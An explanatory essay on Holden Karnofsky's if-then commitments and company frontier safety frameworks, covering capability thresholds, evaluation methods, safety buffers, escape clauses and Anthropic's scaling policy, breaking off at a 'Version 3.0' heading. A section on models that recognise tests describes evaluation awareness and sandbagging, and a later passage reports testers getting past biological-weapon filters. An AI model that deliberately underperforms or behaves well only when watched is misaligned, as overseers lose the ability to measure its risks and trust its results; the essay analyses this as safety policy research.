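# Karnofsky's case for if-then commitments on AI safety

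## Karnofsky's proposal and where it came from

An if-then commitment is an advance promise or rule about dangerous AI. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer must delay the model until they are. A company can make such a promise voluntarily, and a government can impose one by law. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and AI safety researcher, set out the case in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published in September 2024. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already written roughly similar policies. These policies are generally called frontier safety frameworks, and if-then commitments are still a key part of them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

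Capability X is the capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire". It is the level of dangerous ability at which a model needs extra protection. The safeguards are mainly measures to stop users from misusing the model and thieves from taking it. A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called its weights, which are set during training. Theft matters because anyone with a copy of this file can run the model on their own machines and cheaply remove its restrictions.

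Karnofsky had a personal stake in AI policy. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and is married to Daniela Amodei, the president and a co-founder of Anthropic. When he left Open Philanthropy for Carnegie in April 2024, a reader of his announcement guessed that he was among the people who would lose the most money if AI development paused. Karnofsky (2024), in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, answered that he had "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away". He added that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he argued for would, if anything, lower the value of his wife's shares. His claim about the shares is plausible if the alternative is no rule at all, but less plausible if the alternative is an immediate pause, which would cost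 Anthropic much more than a conditional one.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy, as Mathews and Goldman reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband to work on the company's AI safety strategy* (2025). Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026) that by October 2026 each of the company's seven co-founders held shares worth about $14 billion and that they have promised to give most of them away.

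### The worked example

Most of the Carnegie paper works through a single commitment, which addresses the risk that a chatbot could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and only a small fraction of them would want to. If a model could coach anyone through the work, that expertise would no longer be scarce.

The threshold is a model that can advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, Karnofsky described someone who probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the field. He counted as a substantial chance, for instance, anything over 10 percent. He left open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but gave Covid-19, with an estimated 7 to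 13 million excess deaths, as one point of reference.

If a model has that ability, the developer needs two safeguards. It may deploy the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice out of it, and it may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Secure storage is not enough alone, because in 2024 users could still "jailbreak" leading models, using certain patterns of dialogue to get round their training to refuse. Resistance to jailbreaking is not enough alone either, because a thief with the weights could remove the refusals. A developer that cannot manage both safeguards should not deploy the model, or even store it. A company that trains the model before it has somewhere safe to keep it would therefore break the rule, and Karnofsky noted that complying probably means pausing development earlier, at the first warning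 signs.

Taken strictly, the storage condition would also rule out releasing such a model as an open model, whose weights anyone can download. Karnofsky saw a case for this restriction but did not insist on it. He argued that open models have large benefits and that some risks might justify tighter security at companies that keep their weights private, but not giving up those benefits.

For illustration, Karnofsky assumed a version of the commitment whose benefits outweigh its downsides, but he did not try to show that one exists. He was also describing the models of 2024 when he wrote that even the best ones probably lacked the dangerous capability. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its safeguards against this danger because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, as Karnofsky recounted in the February 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

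### Origins

In 2023 Karnofsky worked on the scheme with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals. METR's term was "responsible scaling policy", or RSP, where scaling means making AI systems more capable. In its September 2023 post *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, METR credited the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. The newsletter Transformer also counts the British government among the pioneers, because its ministers were promoting "responsible capability scaling" at about the same time.

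METR wanted a good policy to cover five things:

- **Limits:** which observations about a model's capabilities would show that further scaling is unsafe, or strongly might be.
- **Protections:** which safeguards the developer needs in order to contain the risk.
- **Evaluation:** how the developer will catch early warning signs in time.
- **Response:** whether the developer is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and the protections cannot catch up quickly.
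- **Accountability:** how outsiders can verify that the developer keeps its word, and how it can change the policy without haste or secrecy.

Karnofsky's 2024 formula states the limits, the protections and the response in two sentences. Those sentences are meaningless without evaluation and accountability, which he discussed separately. METR also looked further ahead than his example does, considering models that could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt without human help. It suggested that for an AI with the potential to cause human extinction, a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

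The first company policy came out a week before METR's post. Anthropic (2023) put its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September and described it as in the spirit of the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. The policy addresses catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It centers on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each of which pairs a degree of capability with a set of safeguards. The levels are loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials.

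ASL-1 is for systems that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the models of the day, including Claude 2, which showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were too unreliable to be useful or offered nothing that a search engine could not. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or shows a low level of ability to act autonomously. At that level, Anthropic would need security strong enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights and even a state could do so only at significant expense. It would also have to have experts try intensively to draw out dangerous behaviour before it deployed the model. These two requirements closely resemble the safeguards in Karnofsky's example.

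Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined, promising to define it before training any ASL-3 model, and admitted that this was "building the airplane while flying it". It also committed to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safeguards. Anthropic called this pledge perhaps the policy's most notable aspect in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a short summary of the policy. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, in a revision that Karnofsky led.

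OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Karnofsky compared the three in the Carnegie Endowment paper and found that they overlapped heavily with his example. OpenAI graded risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories. It would deploy a model only if the risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would develop a model further only if the risk was high or lower. This made "high" the threshold for safeguards and "critical" the threshold for stopping development. Google DeepMind defined "Critical Capability Levels" (the "ifs", in Karnofsky's terms) and graded lists of security and deployment measures (possible "thens"), but did not fix which measures went with which level. It would decide case by case and planned to map measures to levels later.

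Karnofsky credited the name "if-then commitments" to a different paper, evidently *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), which first appeared in October 2023, a month after METR's post. The version published in *Science* in May 2024 urged the major AI companies to promptly lay out "if-then" commitments, meaning specific safety measures that a company will take if it finds specific red-line capabilities in its systems. It proposed these commitments as a stopgap to "bridge the time until regulations are complete", within a plan that also had governments ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it where necessary. Karnofsky made the commitments the centre of his proposal, though he too expected regulation to take over.

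### The argument

Karnofsky did not number his argument, but it comes to roughly this:

1. People who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive, or whether it will, can still agree on what a developer should do if it does.
2. A stated threshold gives the designers of evaluations something definite to test for.
3. A threshold with safeguards attached lets a company plan: if it expects the capability in so many years, it knows what it must have built by then.
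4. Companies that keep such commitments voluntarily will find out which practices work, and regulators can then adopt those.
5. So companies should adopt if-then commitments now, while the science is young, and other institutions should encourage them.

The claims about testing and planning are modest, and companies gave some support to the one about planning. Anthropic stated that its security and safety teams had greatly increased hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 standard in time. This is self-reported, but the mechanism is plausible and needs no enforcement. Looking back in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky attributed the effect to embarrassment, since a company that has publicly tied safe development to a standard will work hard to avoid falling short of it. He also hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to build good safeguards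 because they could not release powerful models without them.

The proposal's political appeal rests mostly on the claim that people who disagree about AI risk can support the same commitment. Someone who expects the dangerous capability next year can support it because it will soon require real safeguards. Someone who expects the capability in fifty years, or never, can support it because it will require little beyond testing. Neither has to persuade the other. But they agree only because they predict different things, and one of them will be wrong. If the capability does arrive, the sceptics will have to accept safeguards they thought would probably never be required, and they will have a strong motive to deny that the model has crossed the threshold. METR made the same claim of broad appeal in 2023, but added in brackets "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!"

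Agreeing on the form of the commitment also doesn't settle where the threshold lies. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) classifies capability thresholds as a type of "risk acceptance criteria", conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead. That seems right, but it is a problem for the argument. Choosing a 10 percent chance of success over a 1 percent chance means deciding how much danger the public should bear, and the people who disagreed about the danger in the first place are likely to disagree about that as well. The early frameworks already differed. For much the same threat, Karnofsky, the only one to attach a probability, imagined a college-educated person with no relevant training. OpenAI's "high" level assumed basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory biology course. Google DeepMind wrote of a "non-expert", and Anthropic wrote of a substantial increase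 in risk without specifying a type of person.

If-then commitments also raise the question of who bears the burden of proof. Read literally, "if a model has capability X" lets the developer carry on until somebody finds X. Bengio and colleagues thought this was the wrong default for powerful systems, because tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. They wrote that developers should have to demonstrate that their plans keep the risk within acceptable limits. Two people could sign the same if-then commitment and still disagree completely about what follows from an inconclusive test. Karnofsky's proposal goes some way towards the stricter view, because safeguards can be required when tests suggest that the threshold is near. This leaves a margin for error, but the optimist and the pessimist again disagree about how wide it should be.

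*Retroactive if-then commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the argument about agreement against the companies. It asks readers to imagine conditions people might have written in 2020, for example that developers should pause if an AI appears to deceive or pretends to share its makers' aims. It argues that models have since met or nearly met those conditions, so companies should pause now. This is weak evidence about real commitments, because nobody signed those conditions in 2020 and hindsight makes it easy to pick ones that have come true. But it does suggest how readily people can reinterpret a loosely worded condition once a model is close to meeting it, which is a reason to want conditions with numbers, like Karnofsky's.

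The premise holds in a weaker form, in that people who accept the if-then form at least agree on which question to argue about. Karnofsky made this point about open models. He hoped that people could move from arguing over whether open models are good or bad to asking where the tripwires are and how to test for them.

### The timeline and the conceded limits

Karnofsky sketched how he expected the idea to mature. In the one to two years after September 2024, more companies would publish voluntary commitments, governments and civil society groups might publish their own, and companies that already had commitments would learn what was practical. From about then on, formal industry standards and outside audits would become more important. Regulation could follow once the practices were mature enough, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now". Until then, he thought it too early for lawmakers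 to prescribe particular commitments. His sketch has held up fairly well on regulation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* names laws in California, New York and the European Union that built on company frameworks.

The most important limit Karnofsky conceded is that voluntary commitments alone are unlikely to keep risks low. He wrote that companies would not forgo large commercial opportunities to keep a promise, and that as a capability became cheaper to build, more developers would have it and fewer of them would follow the same rules. He concluded that governments should regulate AI developers more strictly than the developers would regulate themselves, and that international coordination would probably be necessary too. METR had also written in 2023 that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Uneven adoption could even do harm by slowing careful companies while careless ones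 moved ahead, so Karnofsky allowed an escape clause for that case.

The proposal is also limited by what anyone can know in advance. Karnofsky described the whole effort as "experimenting and prototyping", and warned that if extremely dangerous capabilities came within a few years, nobody should assume that the commitments would be good enough to contain them. His follow-up that December, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (Karnofsky, 2024), argued for releasing risk management practices early and improving them in use, as the industry does with its products. If-then commitments suit catastrophes that a developer can foresee and prevent, but they are poorly suited to harm that builds up over many small incidents, where he thought it might be better to watch for trouble and react. The risks that get attention today may also turn out to be the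 wrong ones, although strong security for model weights would help against many risks that nobody has yet thought of.

Karnofsky conceded that testers will probably never be able to rule out entirely that a model has a dangerous capability. Different prompts, further training or better tools may bring out an ability they missed. He wrote that the framework is unlikely to be conservative enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

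## How a developer can tell that a model has crossed a capability threshold

A developer that has made an if-then commitment must find out whether its newest model has the capability in question. For advice on weapons, the decisive experiment would compare two groups of determined, reasonably talented people without relevant expertise. Both groups would get some money, several months and basic equipment to make and release a particular weapon, but only the first would get the model. If the first group succeeded fairly often, and more often than the second, the model would have crossed the threshold. Nobody can run this experiment, since it would mean making and releasing the weapon, so in the Carnegie Endowment paper Karnofsky described a range of substitutes, from expensive, realistic tests to cheaper, more approximate ones.

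### From laboratory trials to question sets

The closest substitute is a laboratory trial in which volunteers attempt harmless tasks that resemble the hardest parts of making the weapon, such as working with a pathogen that cannot spread between people. Such a trial is expensive and slow, and in 2024 developers mostly relied on quicker methods.

In a different kind of trial, a human expert plays the part of a future AI, and only some participants can message the expert while they work. Researchers learn which steps novices fail at and when advice helps most, though the trial doesn't directly measure what any existing model can do. They can also turn the transcripts into automatic tests. For example, if a participant sent the expert a photograph of an experiment in progress, researchers can show a model the same photograph and compare its diagnosis with the expert's. The trial also tests the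 theory behind the threshold. If novices fail even with an expert's advice, an AI that matches the expert is less dangerous than people feared.

The easiest tests to run are sets of questions about chemistry and biology. A model that can't answer them can't coach a novice through making a weapon, because any adviser able to do that could also answer the questions. A model that answers well may or may not be dangerous, since plenty of people could pass a virology exam and still be little use to a novice at a laboratory bench.

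A poor score is reassuring only if the model was showing its full ability, so Karnofsky wanted skilled people to have the time and resources to get the best performance they could from it. Anthropic warned in 2023 of a simpler problem, in which a model trained to be harmless refuses a test question that it could have answered. Testers can also overestimate a model that has memorised the answers to similar questions.

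### Choosing a threshold that someone can test

Easy tests were good enough while models failed them. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (December 2024) considered what developers would need once models passed them. The companies' loosely worded thresholds did little harm while models fell short however the wording was read, but nobody could use them to design a harder, more definitive test without a lot of interpretation.

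Karnofsky proposed pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For the weapons threshold, a model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task that is as difficult as making the weapon. A developer can justify using a simpler test by arguing that a model that fails it would also fail the limit eval. A model that passes the limit eval might still lack the dangerous capability in the real world, but the developer would have no practical way left to check. Karnofsky thought the developer should then arguably assume a strong possibility of danger and adopt the costly safeguards.

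He chose his candidate thresholds by five criteria:

- A model with the capability would plausibly create a risk beyond those that society already faces.
- Reducing the risk could take difficult safeguards. If cheap ones would do, developers can adopt them at once and need no commitment.
- Without safeguards, there is a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
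- The description of the capability is clear enough to guide the design of a limit eval.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

These criteria gave Karnofsky six candidate thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons (one concerning novices, the other state programmes), two for cyberattacks, one for cheap mass persuasion, and one for AI that automates or dramatically accelerates AI research. He thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for the cyberattack thresholds than for some of the others. The criteria are sensible, but the selection depends mostly on the one about damage, and he acknowledged that nobody had published an in-depth analysis of the damage for any of the six. He relied on rough estimates and conversations with companies, government institutes and specialists.

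### The safety buffer

A developer that waits for a test to demonstrate a dangerous capability will already have a dangerous model. Anthropic's first policy tried to avoid this with a safety buffer, a gap between the test result that triggers action and the capability the company fears. It measured the gap in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without improved training methods. The company committed to testing a model whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold, even partway through training. It aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to trigger at a sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute.

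Suppose that danger begins at an effective compute of C. With a 6x buffer, the tests should trigger at C/6. In the worst case, a model is just below C/6 when the company tests it, so training continues. The next test comes when the model's effective compute has grown fourfold, to about 0.67C. This test triggers and training stops, with the model still a factor of 1.5 below the danger point. The buffer has to be larger than the interval between tests for this to work. With a 3x buffer and the same interval, the tests would trigger at C/3, and a model that had just missed the trigger could reach 1.33C before the next test.

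The factor of 1.5 has to cover everything that the testers missed. If someone later finds a way of prompting the model or connecting it to tools that is equivalent to doubling its effective compute, the model at 0.67C will perform like one at 1.33C without a large new training run. Poor testing also uses up the margin. If the testers bring out only what a model with half the effective compute could do, the tests will trigger at C/3 instead of C/6, and the next test may again come too late.

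Anthropic promised to repeat the tests every three months to catch improvements in tools and fine-tuning. It also counted a model as having reached ASL-3 if the best techniques known to the company could bring out the dangerous capability for less than 1 percent of the cost of training. Neither rule protects against a technique that nobody has invented yet. That gap matters most if the weights are stolen, because the company cannot take them back.

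The calculation also assumes that Anthropic knows where C is, and in 2023 it could only guess. The policy therefore allowed for false alarms. If a test was triggered and a closer look showed it had been too cautious, the company could write new tests, amend the policy and resume training. This is reasonable for a young science, but it leaves the company to judge whether the alarm was false just when it would have the most to lose by stopping.

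### Models that recognise tests

Everything so far assumes that the model is not working against the testers. Researchers call it "evaluation awareness" when a model recognises that it is being tested, and "sandbagging" when it deliberately does worse than it could. Anthropic's first policy had already noted that a misaligned ASL-4 model might conceal its abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but listed as one limitation of this argument that these capabilities might be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believed.

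A model that recognises a test is less of a problem for measuring capability than for measuring behaviour. If it behaves well because it knows someone is watching, the test of its behaviour is unreliable, but it may still answer biology questions as well as it can. Sandbagging, or failing on purpose, is the greater danger here. The only conclusion easy tests support is that a model is far from the threshold if it fails them, and failure no longer shows this if it could be deliberate. Training the model on the task before testing it, as Anthropic's protocol envisaged, should make deliberate failure harder to keep up, but it doesn't rule it out.

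### The grey zone in biology

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without having found that a model could guide a novice to a biological weapon. It explained in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick, easy tests, which weakened the case that the risk was low but was not strong evidence that it was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". A developer should expect the same ambiguity if its easy tests can show that the risk is low but cannot show that it is high.

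A developer can try to resolve the uncertainty with a harder test. Anthropic wrote that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous. It did not name the trial, but probably meant the one that *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the same month. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for that trial, and the researchers thanked staff at Anthropic and several other AI companies.

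The trial closely resembles the laboratory experiment Karnofsky described. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous content. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus.

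The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five without (6.6 percent). The models seemed to help with parts of the work. Among people with models, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. The researchers later pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

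At face value, this result puts the models of mid-2025 below Karnofsky's threshold. About 5 percent of novices finished a simplified version of the work, while the threshold he suggested was a more than 10 percent chance of success with a real weapon. But he imagined an attacker with six months, and the participants had at most 156 hours. Many of them also made limited use of the models. Four in ten never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

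Too few participants succeeded for the trial to settle much. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also warned against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

Participants got access to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week of the trial, and by the time the results came out, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. Anthropic complained that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. A result like this one can show that last year's model was probably safe, but that is of limited use to a developer deciding whether to release the next one.

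Computer-based tests are faster than laboratory trials, but their results can be very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On one test of practical virology knowledge, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277. The models clearly helped novices answer questions, but the laboratory trial did not show that they helped novices finish the work. A developer with only computer-based results would therefore have reason to worry, but could not tell how serious the risk was.

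All this strengthens the objection, which Anthropic conceded in 2023, that nobody can currently establish a true upper limit on what a model can do. A model might therefore cross the threshold without anyone knowing, and the commitment would offer false comfort. Defenders of the commitment can reply that a developer can put the safeguards in place as soon as it can no longer show that the model is safe, even if it doesn't know whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this and reported that the cost was reasonable.

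The reply works well for models that score high on the tests, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Bengio and colleagues wanted. It doesn't help when a model scores low because testers failed to bring out its abilities, since nothing then prompts the precaution. Precaution is also harder when the required safeguards are demanding. Anthropic doubted that it could meet the requirements of higher levels on its own, and it found that its own uncertainty gave it a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act.

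### The threshold for AI research

Karnofsky's December paper offered two versions of a threshold for AI research. In one, AI can do all the work of a top company's main research teams at a similar cost. In the other, AI dramatically speeds up progress, by whatever means, compared with the pace of 2022 to 2024. A developer can check for the second by tracking how quickly its models are improving and looking for a change, without testing any particular task.

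The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a threshold of the second kind. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarised it as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it reached before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. This version no longer includes a pledge to pause, but it requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports, with outside review in certain circumstances.

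In early November 2026 Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build rather than on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports on that model's testing, Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing also counted expected progress. Counting it lets the company act before the acceleration shows up in its data, as a safety buffer would, but it also makes the finding a forecast that outsiders will struggle to test.

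Even the observed part is hard to measure. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days before Anthropic's announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of an index of benchmark performance and estimated that scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The threshold is 2, so the data are consistent with a rate above or below it. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration and described that judgement as substantially uncertain.

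Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She also estimated how much researchers' labour must be boosted to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. For better methods alone to double the overall pace, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally in a standard economic model, the boost to labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times. Because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, she put the boost needed by now at about ten times.

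Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times, which is consistent with Cotra's figure, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February report, which argued that the risk from automated research was low. METR found that the survey provided little evidence and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The staff's agreement with Cotra's figure therefore adds only a little evidence.

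### Whether an outsider can check

A developer may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and outsiders may not see the evidence the developer has. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite and showed a closer call than the public wording suggested. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible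 that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR found this out because Anthropic gave it access. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free for the work. METR had less favorable terms when it reviewed another part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not ask for redactions.

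In the November assessment, Anthropic used its right to redact to remove a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its main conclusions and state where they depended on redacted material. It added that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about how to interpret it. Anthropic's reason is credible, since evidence of how AI speeds up research may also show competitors how to do it. But the redactions prevent the public from checking most of the evidence for METR's conclusions.

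Outsiders can still test the models that companies release, as METR does. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

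## What a crossed threshold requires, and whether a company should promise to pause

The safeguards required when a model crosses a threshold reduce the danger, but the promise binds the company only if it must wait for them before going ahead. A company that promises defences against jailbreaks but would release the model without them has only announced a plan. If it can't release the model, or even train it, until the defences work, everyone at the company who wants the model has a reason to help build them. Anthropic hoped for this effect when it wrote its first policy. It wanted its large and growing staff to treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching models.

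The length of the delay depends on the safeguard. A company might build filters for dangerous questions in months. Securing its systems against the best-resourced states could take years, and a report by the research institute RAND, which Anthropic cites, called that level of security "currently not possible". The same promise can therefore delay a launch or force the company to stop competing.

### The argument over pausing in 2023

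When the first policies appeared, many people who worried about AI were calling for an immediate pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that RSPs were "pauses done right" because they stated what would make a developer stop and what it had to do before resuming, while a call to pause left open what would end it. His case depended on governments later turning the policies into regulation.

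Karnofsky would have preferred a worldwide pause, but thought a conditional one could win wider support. He expected this broader consensus to make well-designed, well-enforced regulation easier to get. He was less sure about a pause by only some developers, which he thought might backfire.

Some critics answered that the danger was present, so the condition for stopping had already been met. Others wanted the burden of proof to lie with developers. Critics also objected that a company pausing until it feels safe has to make that judgment while its rivals gain on it, under the same pressure that made it hurry. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was among those who wanted to tell policymakers that progress was already too fast. He favoured limiting the computing power companies could use for training. Such limits would not require tests for dangerous capabilities, but they would also hold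 back harmless models.

The objection about competition has held up best, since Anthropic later gave competition as its main reason for dropping its promise to pause. But the critics' alternative has not been more successful. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that he had seen almost no political appetite for limiting the size of training runs, and that the record was even stronger evidence against campaigns for an immediate pause. Hubinger conceded the same year that people should now put less weight on his theory of how RSPs would help, because the regulation it depended on had become very unlikely.

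### Escape clauses

METR's 2023 text on these commitments anticipated the problem of competition. It suggested that a developer could include an exception for cases where rivals' continued scaling posed unacceptably high risks. The developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It could then continue scaling in some scenarios, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the exception, that its own scaling was no longer safe, and that the catastrophic risks were immediate. It would also have to keep working with governments on limits that would bind all developers.

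The sample clause in Karnofsky's Carnegie paper is much looser. It lets a company stop complying if a developer that doesn't follow the same rules is close to building more capable models. It does not require the company to lobby first or admit anything, although Karnofsky referred readers to METR's version for more detail.

GovAI traced how Anthropic's own clause broadened over time. The first policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its additional contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own systems, and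 press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI added a similar provision to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, as long as this does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, so a minimum standard still applies. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework says that the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones, but it names no triggering event, does not require the company to acknowledge a change, and sets no minimum standard if others fail to adopt them.

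The weakness of all these clauses is that one capable developer that ignores the rules can release the others from them. METR's version was meant to make using the clause damaging for a company, which would have to declare publicly that it was doing something unsafe. Karnofsky helped write METR's text and now thinks it relied on overestimates of what tests would reveal and how willing policymakers would be to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe. He expected that if a company invoked such a clause in the political climate of early 2026, nobody would be alarmed and other developers would learn that they could drop their commitments too.

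### What the commitment achieved inside Anthropic

Karnofsky, writing as an insider, credits the policy with Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks that seek help with biological and chemical weapons. Researchers prioritised "constitutional classifiers", separate models that screen questions and answers, largely because the policy required robustness. Coordination was harder. Staff had to build the classifiers into live products, keep them cheap and fast, handle complaints about wrongly blocked questions, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and make sure that partners selling the models ran the same filters. Karnofsky thought that without a public goal, some teams would have prioritised this work and others would not, leaving the defences weak. He was unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

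Outsiders disagreed about how strong the defences were. Habryka guessed that about ten hours' work would still get a dangerous answer out of any model, but his main example concerned a chemical weapon that the safeguards did not cover at the time. The testers who produced that example later got past the biological filters too, after about 40 hours of work. They reported the flaw, which has since been fixed. Judging by these figures, the defences seem to be a real obstacle for a casual user but a small one for someone prepared to spend months on a weapon.

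Karnofsky thought the policy's effect on security was mixed. It led Anthropic to expand its security work and to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes a very large file such as a model's weights harder to steal. But he worried that the focus on weights had drawn effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would protect against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required. Some thought it had to stop even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. According to Anthropic's log of changes, a revision on 14 May 2025 excluded all sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope, where the earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The revision may have been a sensible correction, but it also made the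 standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic activated it.

The policy did little for the higher safety levels. Staff generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protection against state-backed thieves, and leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Teams could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He concluded that a commitment drives work best when its target is ambitious but achievable, and that Anthropic had instead based its targets on what would make the risk low.

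### Version 3.0

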